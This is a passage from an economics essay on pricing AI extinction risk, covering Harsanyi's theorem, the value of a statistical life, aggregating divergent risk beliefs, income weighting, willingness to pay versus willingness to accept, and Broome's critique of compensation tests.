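The argument is then about the premises, which some people reject. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may deny that a planner must be indifferent whenever everyone else is. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another defence of Harsanyi, by Broome and Risse. He grants that they identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it settles the matter.

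Sen's objection gives no reason to prefer the money sum, because the VSL also comes from people's choices about risk. If those choices are a poor guide to welfare, the VSL is too.

### From willingness to pay to expected utility

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, show how the two sums fit together. Take a person with wealth c who survives the year with probability p. Her utility is u(c) if she lives and v(c) if she dies. The utility v can be more than zero because people care what happens to their heirs, though extinction would leave none. Her expected utility is

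U = p × u(c) + (1 − p) × v(c).

If her risk of dying falls by a small amount r, her expected utility rises by r × (u − v). If she gives up a dollar, it falls by her expected marginal utility of money,

L = p × u′(c) + (1 − p) × v′(c),

which averages what the dollar would be worth to her alive and what it would be worth to her dead. Her WTP is the payment w at which the loss cancels the gain, so L × w = r × (u − v). Dividing both sides by L and by r gives

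VSL = w/r = (u − v)/L.

WTP for a small reduction in risk is therefore the gain in expected utility divided by L. For a resident of the town with the contaminated well, let one unit of utility be the difference between living and dying. Her VSL is $10 million, so L, the value of a dollar to her, is one ten-millionth of a unit. Removing the 1-in-10,000 risk adds 0.0001 units of expected utility, and dividing by L gives the $1,000 she would pay.

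Costs work the same way. A tax of $800 takes away 800 × L units of utility, and dividing by L turns it back into $800. The total of everyone's net gains in dollars is therefore

ΔU₁/L₁ + ΔU₂/L₂ + … + ΔUₙ/Lₙ,

where each ΔU is the change in one person's expected utility after paying a share of the cost. This is Harsanyi's sum with a weight of 1/L for each person. Adler and colleagues call the two "locally equivalent", meaning that the match holds for changes small enough to leave L almost the same.

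Dollars thus supply the common unit and the weights missing from Harsanyi's theorem. The unit is common because if we double the scale of Ann's utility, her L doubles too and her WTP stays the same. An economist can therefore apply the Kaldor–Hicks test without asking whether Ann is better off than Bob. But weighting welfare by 1/L is still a choice. If a dollar matters half as much to Ann as to Bob, perhaps because she is richer, the money sum gives her welfare twice the weight of his.

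The value of a statistical life (VSL) also depends on how much danger a person is already in. Suppose two equally wealthy people get no utility from money after they die. One has a 99 percent chance of surviving the year and the other has a 90 percent chance. The person in more danger has a VSL 10 percent higher because she is less likely to be alive to enjoy the money she keeps, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. A planner who adds up welfare with equal weights would value the same reduction in risk equally for both. Adding up money favours the person in more danger. Some people would welcome this as a duty of rescue, but it happens only because money is worth less to her.

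### When the two sums agree

Suppose a planner has decided on the right weights for Harsanyi's sum. An extra dollar for a person with weight a adds a × L to that sum, and this product is the person's distributional weight. Multiplying each person's net gain in dollars by their distributional weight before adding turns the money sum into Harsanyi's sum. Adler and colleagues describe this approach as influential in Britain and Europe, whereas the unweighted Kaldor–Hicks test dominates in the United States.

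The money sum and the welfare sum always agree if everyone has the same distributional weight, because the weight only changes the scale. They also agree about any measure that makes everyone better off. For example, if mitigation costs $5 a head and each person values it at more than $5, it passes with any positive weights. The sums also agree if people's gains and losses are uncorrelated with how much a dollar matters to them, because the weighted total is then the money total multiplied by the average weight.

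Adding up money and adding up welfare can give different answers when some people lose and a dollar matters more to them than to the people who gain. The $8 million filter for the town's well left 5,000 taxed residents $600 worse off and 5,000 others $1,000 better off, a net gain of $2 million. If a dollar mattered twice as much to the taxed residents, their losses would count as $6 million against gains of $5 million, and the filter would lower total welfare. The two methods disagree once a dollar matters more than about 1.67 times as much to the taxed residents as to the others.

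A defender of the money sum could argue that 1/L is the right weight because governments can redistribute money through taxes. Suppose a government has already moved money until no further transfer would do any good by its own standards. Then a × L must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the government could gain by moving a dollar to someone with a higher a × L, and so the right weights are proportional to 1/L. But the argument assumes that the government can move money without cost and has already moved all it should. Someone who thinks the present distribution of income is unjust can reject the second assumption, and the weights with it.

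Adding up money can disagree with adding up welfare when an agency applies one VSL to everybody. If each person in a group would pay at most $4 for a small reduction in risk, an agency that uses the national VSL might still value the reduction at $10 each and approve a programme that charges them $7 each. Each person would then be $3 worse off by their own valuation. The programme would lower the sum of their expected utilities whatever positive weights were used, so the uniform VSL does not give a Harsanyi sum in such a case. An agency may have good reasons to treat all lives alike, but they would have to be reasons other than maximising that sum.

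In Jones's spending model, none of these differences can appear. His condition for the best amount to spend, u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV, compares utilities. Dividing both sides by u′(c) turns it into a comparison of dollars, in which a dollar of cost must buy a dollar's worth of safety:

1 = −δ′(x) × βV/u′(c).

With one agent, or millions of identical ones, the best amount to spend is the same whether we add up utility or money, because there is only one value of marginal utility, u′(c), to divide by. When people differ, it matters whether we add up their gains in utility directly or first divide each gain by that person's own marginal utility. Jones's model makes no distinction between raising 15.8 percent of GDP through a flat charge on every household and raising it through a tax on AI companies. The model can show how much a country of identical people should spend, but it cannot show whether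 a real country that spends that much has raised total welfare, because that depends on who pays.

### Whose probabilities?

The representative agent also has only one estimate of the risk. Harsanyi's theorem likewise assumes that people agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they want different things, because its gambles have known odds, like a coin toss. Researchers disagree about the risk from AI. In the survey that Jones cites, the mean estimate of existential risk was above 10 percent, higher than the median, so some researchers must have given much higher figures than others.

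Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example of what can go wrong, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each counts winning as 1, losing as −5 and not fighting as 0, and each believes he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning. The duel is therefore worth at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each man, so both want to fight. Yet whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. A planner who weighs the two equally would therefore oppose the duel, whatever the planner believes about who will win. The planner would favor it only if they gave one man more than five times the weight of the other and also shared that man's confidence that he will win.

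Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that the conflict is general. They looked for a rule that derives a group's probabilities from its members' probabilities and the group's values from its members' values. The rule had to adopt any probability that all the members shared, and it could never pick an option when every member preferred another. Only dictatorial rules, which adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's, meet both requirements. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Philippe Mongin reached a similar impossibility result in 1995 when he extended Harsanyi's theorem to people with their own subjective probabilities.

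Gilboa and colleagues blame the Pareto premise. The gentlemen agree to fight only because their disagreement about who should win cancels out their disagreement about who will. Two governments that each expect to win a race to build dangerous AI could agree to race for the same reason. Gilboa and colleagues call this "spurious unanimity" and think a planner need not respect it. They apply the premise only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone accepts. With this restriction, the planner's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities. The planner's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one, and further conditions of the same kind make those weights positive.

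A planner who follows this rule has to average people's beliefs about AI instead of choosing one person's, but there is more than one way to average them. Dietrich (2021) finds in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that if the group must revise its beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, it has to combine probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them and taking a root, while still adding up values.

Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Both then see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

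| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 10 percent | 53 percent |
| Sceptic | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| Ordinary average, taken after each person updates | 5 percent | 27 percent |
| Ordinary average, taken first and then updated | 5 percent | 35 percent |
| Geometric average, in either order | 1 percent | 9.5 percent |

With ordinary averaging, the group's belief depends on whether its members pool their opinions before or after they see the evidence. Geometric averaging removes this dependence, but here it also makes the initial risk estimate about five times smaller. A programme that removed a fixed share of the risk would then be worth about five times less.

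Some people cannot settle on a single probability. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports that in this case, a weakened Pareto principle still implies that every probability the planner uses is a weighted average of ones that individuals hold. People may also pay extra to avoid a danger because nobody knows its probability, which expected utility theory does not allow.

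Analysts who price AI risk apply their own value of r to everyone instead of averaging the public's beliefs. Suppose nine in ten Americans think a safety programme is useless, and the rest think it lowers everyone's risk by one in 100,000. At a VSL of $10 million, 34 million people would each pay $100 and the others would pay nothing, for a total of $3.4 billion. An analyst who thought the true reduction was one in a million would get the same total, because that happens to be the average belief. An analyst who thought it was one in 10,000 would report $340 billion, a hundred times what people would pay.

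There is still a good case for using one probability. When a laboratory has tested a town's water, the council should use the result rather than the residents' guesses. Greaves mentions an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. Harsanyi allowed that the preferences in his theorem might be the ones people would have with perfect information.

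Using people's own beliefs can also make the Kaldor–Hicks test count benefits that don't exist. If two people bet $100 against each other and each thinks they have a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain $50. The test would then count about $100 of benefit, even though the bet only moves $100 from one of them to the other.

The argument against using one analyst's r for AI is that no test can show that well-informed people who disagree with it are mistaken. The analyst's r is an opinion like everyone else's, and applying it to the whole population makes the analyst the dictator in Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem. An average of many informed estimates is easier to defend than one analyst's number and comes closer to what Gilboa and colleagues' premises require, but the choice between an ordinary and a geometric average can still change the answer severalfold.

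The disagreement also weakens Shulman and Thornley's case for expecting citizens to accept cost-benefit analysis. A citizen who sees no danger from AI will feel $10 worse off after paying a $10 tax for AI safety, however large a total the analyst reports.

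## Does the sum count rich people for more?

People who agree about the danger from AI would still pay very different amounts to reduce it, because some are much richer than others. Adding up willingness to pay (WTP) therefore gives a rich person's life more weight than a poor person's, about 20 times as much in the example below. This matters less for extinction than for most hazards, because nobody can lower the risk for the rich alone. Whether mitigation spending raises total welfare depends mainly on who pays for it.

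### Two lives counted three ways

Suppose A and B each have 40 years left to live. A consumes $56,000 a year, the American average in Jones's spending paper, and B consumes $5,600. Both have log utility. An extra dollar is then worth 1/c in utility to someone who consumes c dollars a year, so it is worth ten times as much to B as to A.

Suppose the utility of a year is 4.5 + ln(c/56,000), where c is yearly consumption and death counts as zero. A year is then worth 4.5 units to A, and 40 years are worth 180. B consumes a tenth as much, which lowers the utility of each year by ln 10, or 2.3, to 2.2 units, or about 88 over 40 years. To convert these units into a VSL, we divide by the utility of an extra dollar, which is the same as multiplying by yearly consumption.

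| | A | B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Welfare in the remaining 40 years | 180 units | 88 units | about 2 times |
| VSL | $10.1 million | $0.49 million | about 20 times |

The factor of 20 is a factor of ten multiplied by a factor of two. The factor of ten arises because a dollar matters ten times as much to B, so B gives up fewer dollars for the same safety. Hemel explains in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* that poor people trade money for safety differently because they value their dollars more, not because they value their lives less. The factor of two comes from log utility, which makes a year of B's life worth about half as much as a year of A's. Adding up welfare removes the factor of ten but keeps the factor of two.

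### Who pays for a shared benefit

Now suppose a project costs $6,000 and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points for both people. A would pay up to $10,080 for this and B up to $492. Together they would pay up to $10,572, so the project passes the Kaldor–Hicks test however they divide the cost.

A gains 0.1 percent of 180 units of welfare, or 0.18 units, and B gains 0.088 units. Assume that both pay in equal instalments over 40 years, so that the value of a dollar hardly changes. A $3,000 charge then reduces A's welfare by 3,000/56,000, or 0.054 units, and B's by 3,000/5,600, or 0.54 units, about six times what B gains.

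| How they split the cost | A pays | B pays | Change in A's welfare | Change in B's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $3,000 | $3,000 | +0.13 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| In proportion to income | $5,455 | $545 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| With a lower charge for B | $5,600 | $400 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 |

The same project lowers total welfare under the equal charge and raises it under the proportional one. Even the proportional charge leaves B slightly worse off, because B pays $545 for something B values at $492. If B pays only $400, both people gain, so the project passes with any positive weights. Total welfare rises as long as B pays less than about $1,000.

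The Kaldor–Hicks test can also be too strict. If the same reduction in risk cost $12,000, it would fail the test, because the two people together would be willing to pay only $10,572. But if A paid the whole bill, A would lose 0.03 units of welfare and B would gain 0.09, so total welfare would rise.

Income matters much more when a measure protects some people and not others. Suppose a government can lower the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points either for A or for each of 20 people like B. Protecting A is worth slightly more in money, at $10,080 against about $9,840, but protecting the 20 people is worth almost ten times as much in welfare.

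Preventing extinction doesn't require choosing whom to protect, since a measure against it protects everybody or nobody. We do have to choose when AI safety competes with malaria control for the same budget, or when a disaster would leave survivors. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone is equally likely to be among the 5 billion dead in a global catastrophe. If a famine after a nuclear war killed mostly poor people, valuing its prevention by the victims' own willingness to pay would give a much lower figure.

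### The total for the whole world

At $10 million each, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to $82 quadrillion, or $82,000 trillion. Like the VSL itself, this total is only a rate for pricing small changes in risk. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $82 billion, or $10 per person. Someone like B would pay 49 cents for the same reduction in risk.

To get closer to what people would really pay, economists adjust the VSL for income. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, start from an American VSL of $9.6 million at an average income of $55,980 and carry it to other countries with the formula

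VSL = $9.6 million × (income/$55,980)^η.

Here η is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. From 68 wage studies, they estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere, and they use 1 for their country figures. Masterman and Viscusi find a similar pattern in surveys in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, with an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

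With an elasticity of 1, the VSL ranges from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda, so adding up VSLs in dollars gives one Bermudian as much weight as about 400 Burundians. World income per person averaged roughly $10,500 in 2015, which implies an average VSL of $1.8 million. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a higher world average of $2.7 million, partly because it uses the incomes and prices of 2022. Before the OECD adjusted for income, its average was $5.5 million. The adjustment halved it because most people live in countries poorer than those researchers have studied.

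| Value of each life | World average | World total | American share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | $10 million | $82 quadrillion | 4 percent |
| Adjusted for income, OECD | $2.7 million | $22 quadrillion | 13 percent |
| Adjusted for income, Viscusi and Masterman | $1.8 million | $15 quadrillion | 22 percent |

The values for poor countries are extrapolations. All but two of the 13 foreign countries in Viscusi and Masterman's data, India and Pakistan, have high incomes. Their average VSL for low-income countries is $107,000, but it would be $931,000 with their American elasticity and $1,000 with an elasticity of 2. The log formula in the example of A and B also fails at very low incomes. It implies that life on less than about $620 a year is worse than death, yet average income in Burundi was $260 in 2015 and people there plainly want to live.

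Even so, the uniform and income-adjusted totals differ by a factor of only about four to six, and estimates of the reduction in risk differ by far more.

Counting only Americans also lowers the total greatly. They are 4 percent of the world's people and, even with values adjusted for income, account for less than a quarter of the worldwide total. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package saves about 4.5 million expected lives worldwide. At the OECD's world average, and with the same discounting, those lives are worth about $6.2 trillion, compared with $646 billion for Americans alone. The package would then break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.0065 percentage points instead of 0.06.

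Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including foreigners, because saving their lives is morally important and because the Biden administration counted harm to them when it priced carbon emissions. In 2023 the White House budget office went further and told all agencies to count effects abroad in some cases, usually with separate figures for Americans. The office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A sum that counts only Americans is narrower, but it still shows how much the United States should spend for its own citizens' sake, even if other countries pay nothing.

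### One VSL for everybody

American agencies use one VSL for rich and poor and are reluctant to depart from it. According to Adler and colleagues, officials refused to use a higher value for a rule affecting airline passengers, who have above-average incomes, even though the passengers would have both paid for the rule and benefited from it. But analysts often raise the VSL as the whole country gets richer.

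Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, discusses whether governments should use a single VSL for rich and poor people. Supporters say that a single VSL respects people as equals and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich. Opponents say that it makes poor people buy safety at a price they would refuse. Sunstein argues that which side is right depends on who pays. In his examples, the VSL is $1 million for poor people and $20 million for wealthy people, and the government uses $10 million for both.

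In one case, the government gives communities grants to reduce risks. Poor residents would pay only $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, but the government values it at $100 and covers the cost. The residents gain, unless the money comes out of a programme that would have helped them more. In another case, the government requires safer cars and buyers bear the whole cost. Poor buyers may have to pay up to $100 for something they value at $10. Sunstein accepts that a mandate might help buyers who are badly informed or short-sighted, but he thinks this would have to be shown and could not justify making poor people spend as much on safety as the rich would.

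For a rule on air pollution, Sunstein also needs to know who breathes the cleaner air. Reducing extinction risk is easier to analyze because everyone receives the same reduction, so we only need to trace who bears the costs. Research funded by a progressive income tax resembles the grants he discusses. A safety rule that raises AI companies' costs is closer to his car rule, to the extent that the companies raise their prices and poor people use their services.

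For a shared risk, using a uniform VSL may not change the total. The average of A's and B's VSLs is about $5.3 million, and applying it to both gives the same $10,572 as their separate VSLs. The total changes only when the uniform value differs from the average of the people protected, as it does when an analyst applies an American VSL to the world. Using A's VSL for both people would raise the total to $20,160. That is more than they would pay together, and spending that much would lower total welfare, which would fall once the cost passed about $15,000 even if A paid for everything.

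### Weighting dollars

An alternative is to keep each person's own VSL and apply distributional weights. With log utility and equal concern for everyone's welfare, B's dollars count ten times as much as A's. If each pays $3,000 for the $6,000 project, A gains $7,080 and B loses $2,508. The weighted total, in A's dollars, is $7,080 − $25,080, a loss of $18,000. If they pay in proportion to income, the weighted total is a gain of about $4,100. Adding up welfare gave the same verdicts, because the distributional weights cancel the money sum's weighting by 1/L.

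Weights can also make every life count equally, even though people would pay different amounts for safety. If the VSL is proportional to income and the weights are inversely proportional to it, the two cancel, and every life has the same weighted value.

The budget office's 2023 guidance let agencies use weights based on an elasticity of 1.4, under which a dollar would count 25 times as much for B as for A. As Febrizio and colleagues note, agencies could make the weighted figures their main estimate but still had to publish the unweighted ones. The weights did not apply to deaths, and the office withdrew the guidance after it had applied to new proposals for less than a year.

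Combining weights with a uniform VSL can harm the people the weights are meant to help. Suppose an analyst values both lives at $10 million and then counts B's gains and losses ten times. B would pay $492 for the reduction in risk, but it counts as $100,000. A charge of $3,000 counts as only $30,000, so the project seems to make B far better off when it actually makes B worse off. Sunstein says forcing poor people to overpay in this way is "not a very nice thing to do".

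Hemel studies a 2014 American rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars, and finds that who benefits depends on the choice of VSL. The rule burdens poorer groups and benefits richer ones if the VSL varies with income, but poorer people are the main beneficiaries if everyone has the same VSL. He still concludes that agencies should keep equal VSLs and unweighted dollars, because of the message unequal values would send, the information weights require, and the agencies' own limits.

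His worry about information is weaker for extinction than for car safety, because an agency does not have to find out who benefits. The agency could publish the usual total with a table of who pays, and readers could apply their own weights.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Adler and colleagues start from a social welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes by how well off everyone is, and work out the value of lowering each person's risk. A rule that simply adds up welfare still favours the richer of two people who face the same risk, as it favours A by two to one. They compare it with prioritarian rules, which give a gain more weight the worse off the recipient is.

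One such rule adds up the logarithms of people's expected utilities. B's gain from the project is half as large as A's, but each unit of it counts for twice as much because B's expected utility is half of A's, so the two reductions in risk count equally. Under a rule that gives even more priority to the worse off, B's reduction would count for more than A's.

Under the logarithmic rule, the project still fails if A and B pay equally and passes if they pay in proportion to income. If A paid the whole cost, the project would pass at any cost up to $20,160, the figure that came from applying A's VSL to both people. Using an American VSL for the whole world therefore makes sense to someone who gives every person's survival equal weight and expects people as rich as Americans to pay.

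Prioritarians can also apply the extra weight to how people's lives turn out instead of to their prospects. If death counts as zero, such a rule always gives the richer person's survival more weight, though less than two to one in this example. Either approach violates one of Harsanyi's premises. A planner who applies the weight to expected utilities no longer follows expected utility theory, while one who applies it to outcomes may reject a gamble that everyone prefers. Prioritarians also need a meaningful zero for welfare, whereas Harsanyi's sum only requires comparing gains and losses.

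### Lives or years of life

Age raises a similar problem. Suppose C has A's income but only ten years left to live. C's remaining life is worth 45 units, and C's VSL is $2.5 million, a quarter of A's. A count of lives treats A and C equally, while a count of life-years gives A four times the weight. The OECD advises against adjusting the VSL for age because the evidence is not strong enough.

Counting life-years instead of lives hardly changes the total for extinction, because the victims are people of every age. Dividing the average VSL by the average number of years left, then multiplying by the years lost, gives the original figure again. Shulman and Thornley's package is worth less in life-years only because they put a lower price on each year. Their figures imply about 44 years lost per American, so at $100,000 a year, a life is worth $4.4 million instead of $7 million.

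Counting years matters more when a government compares extinction with other dangers. If the average person has 40 years left, preventing one expected death from extinction saves four times as many years as preventing a death from a disease that kills people like C. Age also affects who gains from a tax. C would pay at most about $2,500 for the project, so a tax of $3,000 on everyone would leave C worse off, even though C has ten times B's income.

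## Does the sum still hold when the risk is large, and can the dead be compensated?

At $10 million each, the VSLs of 340 million Americans add up to $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of US GDP, which nobody could pay. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, compare a similar total of about $3,000 trillion with 40 years of American output, which has a present value of roughly $800 trillion by their estimate. They conclude that adding up VSLs overstates what a society would pay to save large numbers of lives. The VSL is a rate for small changes in risk. When the risk is large, multiplying by the VSL overstates what people would pay to avoid it and understates the compensation they would require to accept it.

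### Where multiplication fails

Suppose a person has log utility and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the figure in Jones's quick estimate. A danger with probability p will strike at the end of the year, and the person can remove it by paying out of this year's consumption. Giving up a share s of the year's consumption costs −ln(1 − s) units of utility, and removing the danger gains 180p. The most the person would pay is the share that makes these equal:

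s = 1 − e^(−180p).

Now suppose the danger is absent and somebody offers the person money to accept it. Extra consumption equal to a share a of the usual amount adds ln(1 + a) units, so the least the person would take is

a = e^(180p) − 1.

The linear rule gives 180p in both cases. The table shows all three amounts as percentages of one year's consumption. The last two columns replace log utility with a constant minus 1/c, a utility function from Jones's growth models that has an upper bound.

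| Risk | Linear rule | WTP, log utility | WTA, log utility | WTP, with a ceiling | WTA, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 percent | 18 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 percent | 90 | 59 | 146 | 47 | 900 |
| 1 percent | 180 | 83 | 505 | 64 | no sum is enough |
| 10 percent | 1,800 | almost 100 | 6.6 billion | 95 | no sum is enough |

At a risk of 0.01 percent, the linear rule is accurate. At 1 percent, it implies that the person would pay 1.8 years' consumption within a single year to avoid the risk, which is impossible. Persuading the same person to accept the risk would take far more, about five years' worth of extra consumption. If utility has a ceiling, even unlimited consumption this year adds only one unit. No payment within the year can then make up for a risk above 1/180, or 0.56 percent, because such a risk lowers expected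 utility by more than one unit.

Much of this gap arises because the person has to pay or be paid within a year. If they can spread the money over the 40 years they have left, they would pay 4.4 percent of consumption a year to remove a 1 percent risk, or $98,600 in all. They would accept the risk for an extra 4.7 percent a year while they live, or about $104,000. The linear rule gives $100,800, close to both. At a 10 percent risk the two amounts are far apart again, at 36 and 65 percent of consumption a year. If utility has a ceiling, no lifelong payment is enough to make the person accept a risk above about 18 percent.

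A person or a country can spread a large payment over time by borrowing from others, but the world as a whole cannot. A worldwide programme that has to spend its money quickly must therefore take it out of what people would otherwise consume or invest that year.

The linear rule's error is modest for the programmes that analysts have priced so far. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points. Under the linear rule, that reduction is worth 10 percent of a year's consumption on the figures above, while someone who had to pay within the year would give up 9.4 percent. In their preferred case the figures are 50 and 39 percent, but the linear rule would be only 2.5 percent too high if people paid over ten years.

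The rule fails badly when death is certain. To escape certain death, the person in the example would give up 98.9 percent of consumption for life and live on $620 a year. That comes to $2.2 million, less than a quarter of the $10 million VSL. People can't pay more than the VSL to avoid certain death if, as Martin and Pindyck say, the typical VSL is seven times lifetime consumption. Their claim that people would pay much more than the VSL is instead true of the amount people would demand to accept death.

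The dead-anyway effect, which makes money worth less to people in more danger, also grows with the risk. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, notes that people will pay more to lower their chance of dying from 90 to 80 percent than from 20 to 10 percent. In the 40-year example, they would give up 89 percent of consumption for the first reduction and 39 percent for the second. She imagines a planned power station that can afford to clean up its smoke or protect its workers, but not both. The smoke would take more years of life in total, but each worker is in more danger. Adding up WTP can favour protecting the workers, even though more people would then die. Extinction risk does not involve this kind of choice between groups.

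### Who has to pay whom?

Suppose some companies and their customers would pay $50 trillion to build an AI that carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of the year. For simplicity, suppose also that "everyone" is just the 340 million Americans, each consuming $56,000 a year with log utility. If the companies have a right to go ahead, the public would have to pay them to stop and could offer at most $16 trillion. If the public has a right to refuse, the companies would have to pay at least $96 trillion for permission. The companies would therefore build the AI in the first case but not in the second, although its dangers and benefits are the same.

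If people could spread the payments over 40 years, the two amounts would be about $34 trillion and $35 trillion, and the companies would go ahead in both cases. With a 10 percent risk, the amounts would be about $276 trillion and $494 trillion. The companies would then build or abandon an AI worth $400 trillion depending on who held the right.

Economists call such a right an entitlement. For an asteroid, nobody has to settle who holds it because there is no one to charge, so WTP is the natural measure. Shulman and Thornley use WTP for AI as well, as does Jones, because they take the danger as given and ask what people should spend to reduce it. But AI companies create the danger by choice. If a factory planned to contaminate a town's well, few people would think the residents should have to pay the factory to keep the water clean.

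Linnerooth argues that taking away a person's chance of survival is different from increasing it, as in any dispute over property rights. She cites the legal scholar James Blumstein, who observed that the US Supreme Court has required individual consideration before an execution but has not required governments to pay for a haemophiliac's treatment. Neither was writing about AI, but the distinction suggests that a government should use WTP when deciding whether to fund safety research, and WTA when deciding whether to let a company expose the public to a new risk.

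Giving the public the entitlement creates difficulties. Many of the people at risk are also customers, so they help pay for their own danger. A government cannot enforce its citizens' right against a developer in another country, so it may have to spend money on protection anyway. If some people would refuse any sum, as in the table's last column, a strict right to compensation would also let each of them veto the technology. A veto might be acceptable for a 1 percent risk of extinction, but a right to refuse every risk, however small, would stop almost everything. At a risk of one in a million, each person would accept about $10, and it hardly matters who holds the entitlement.

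### Treating deaths as lost consumption

To price large losses of life without multiplying by the VSL, Martin and Pindyck build a model of pandemics that kill a random part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They convert each death into the fall in wealth that would be equally bad for a living person. If the VSL is s times lifetime consumption, and marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, death is as bad as keeping only

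1/(s + 1)

of one's wealth. With s at 7, that is an eighth. A pandemic that kills a share φ of the population is then as bad as a fall in everyone's consumption of

sφ/(1 + sφ).

This is 26 percent if 5 percent of people die, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, and 41 percent if 10 percent die. The linear rule would give 35 and 70 percent.

Martin and Pindyck then calculate what share of consumption society would give up forever to be free of pandemics. Their main case assumes that marginal utility falls faster, in inverse proportion to the cube of consumption. If a pandemic arrives on average every 50 years and kills about 4 percent of the population, society would give up about 10 percent of consumption. The share rises to 18 percent in a calculation that assumes pandemics come twice as often and economic slumps are also more frequent. Lowering s to 2 or 3, because VSLs overstate the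 total, still gives between 4 and 9 percent.

More than a third of the 10 percent is due to the threat of slumps. People who may become poorer have more to fear from a further loss, so the danger of a slump raises the amount they would pay to avoid a pandemic, and vice versa. Yet they would pay less to remove both dangers together than the sum of what they would pay to remove each one alone, because they cannot spend the same income twice. So when the amounts are a large part of income, an analyst who prices AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately and adds up the results can get the wrong total, even if the three risks are independent.

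The conversion is doubtful for extinction. If φ is 1, the formula makes everyone dying as bad as everyone living on an eighth of their present consumption. In the main case, the figure is about 26 percent. Yet Martin and Pindyck remark that most people would much prefer living on a quarter of their normal consumption to dying. The conflict arises because the VSL fixes the utility lost in a death, and the faster marginal utility falls as wealth rises, the smaller the drop in wealth needed to lose that much utility. Their model also lets other people inherit the wealth of the dead, which is impossible if everyone dies.

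### Broome's sealed box

In *Trying to Value a Life*, the philosopher Broome (1978) argued that the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a project passes if the gainers could compensate the losers, is useless for any project that causes deaths. Under this test, the value of a loss is the least money the loser would accept for it. If a project will kill a particular man at once, and he can't leave money to anyone, no finite sum is enough, because he will not be alive to spend it. The project therefore fails the test even if it would spare millions of people great suffering, a result Broome thought could not be right.

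The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a way out. When a government approves a project, it seldom knows whom the project will kill. The project just adds a little to many people's risk, and they would accept modest sums for that. Mishan counted those sums as the cost. Broome replied that this exploits people's ignorance, and gave several examples:

- A computer has put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. While the box is shut, everyone accepts a small payment and the project passes. If someone opens it, the people on the list refuse every offer and the project fails.
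- A government plans to close the only clinic for a rare and fatal disease. It knows from laboratory tests who has the disease but has not told them, so it can still compensate them cheaply.
- One project will kill a known person and another will kill a thousand unknown people. By Mishan's method, the second is better.
- People may ignore a risk of one in ten million. A country of fifty million could then kill five people at random and count their deaths as costing nothing.

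The victims are the same people whether or not anyone knows who they are. A government that knows somebody will die also knows that this person would refuse any sum of money if he knew he would be the victim. Broome wrote that "to know a probability is only a certain sort of ignorance," so he rejected the ex ante valuation, based on people's prospects, in favour of the ex post one, based on what happens to them.

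He did not conclude that a life has infinite value. Perhaps no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, but nobody would infer that a fine day is infinitely valuable. He wrote that money is a stronger measure than roses, but still "not long enough to encompass life and death". When compensation is impossible, the test cannot determine whether a project is worth doing, and a project that kills someone may still be.

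Learning who will die can also lower the total that people would pay. Suppose 100 people each face a 1 percent risk, and each has log utility, a life worth 180 years' consumption and 40 years in which to pay. Together they would pay $9.9 million to remove the risk, or accept $10.4 million to bear it. If they learn which one of them is certain to die and that the rest are safe, that person would pay at most $2.2 million, the others would pay nothing, and no sum would be enough to buy that person's consent. The expected loss of utility is 180 units in both cases. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* finds more generally that information about who is in danger changes the sum of money values but not the sum of expected utilities. The direction of the change depends partly on whether analysts use WTP or WTA.

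### The replies to Broome

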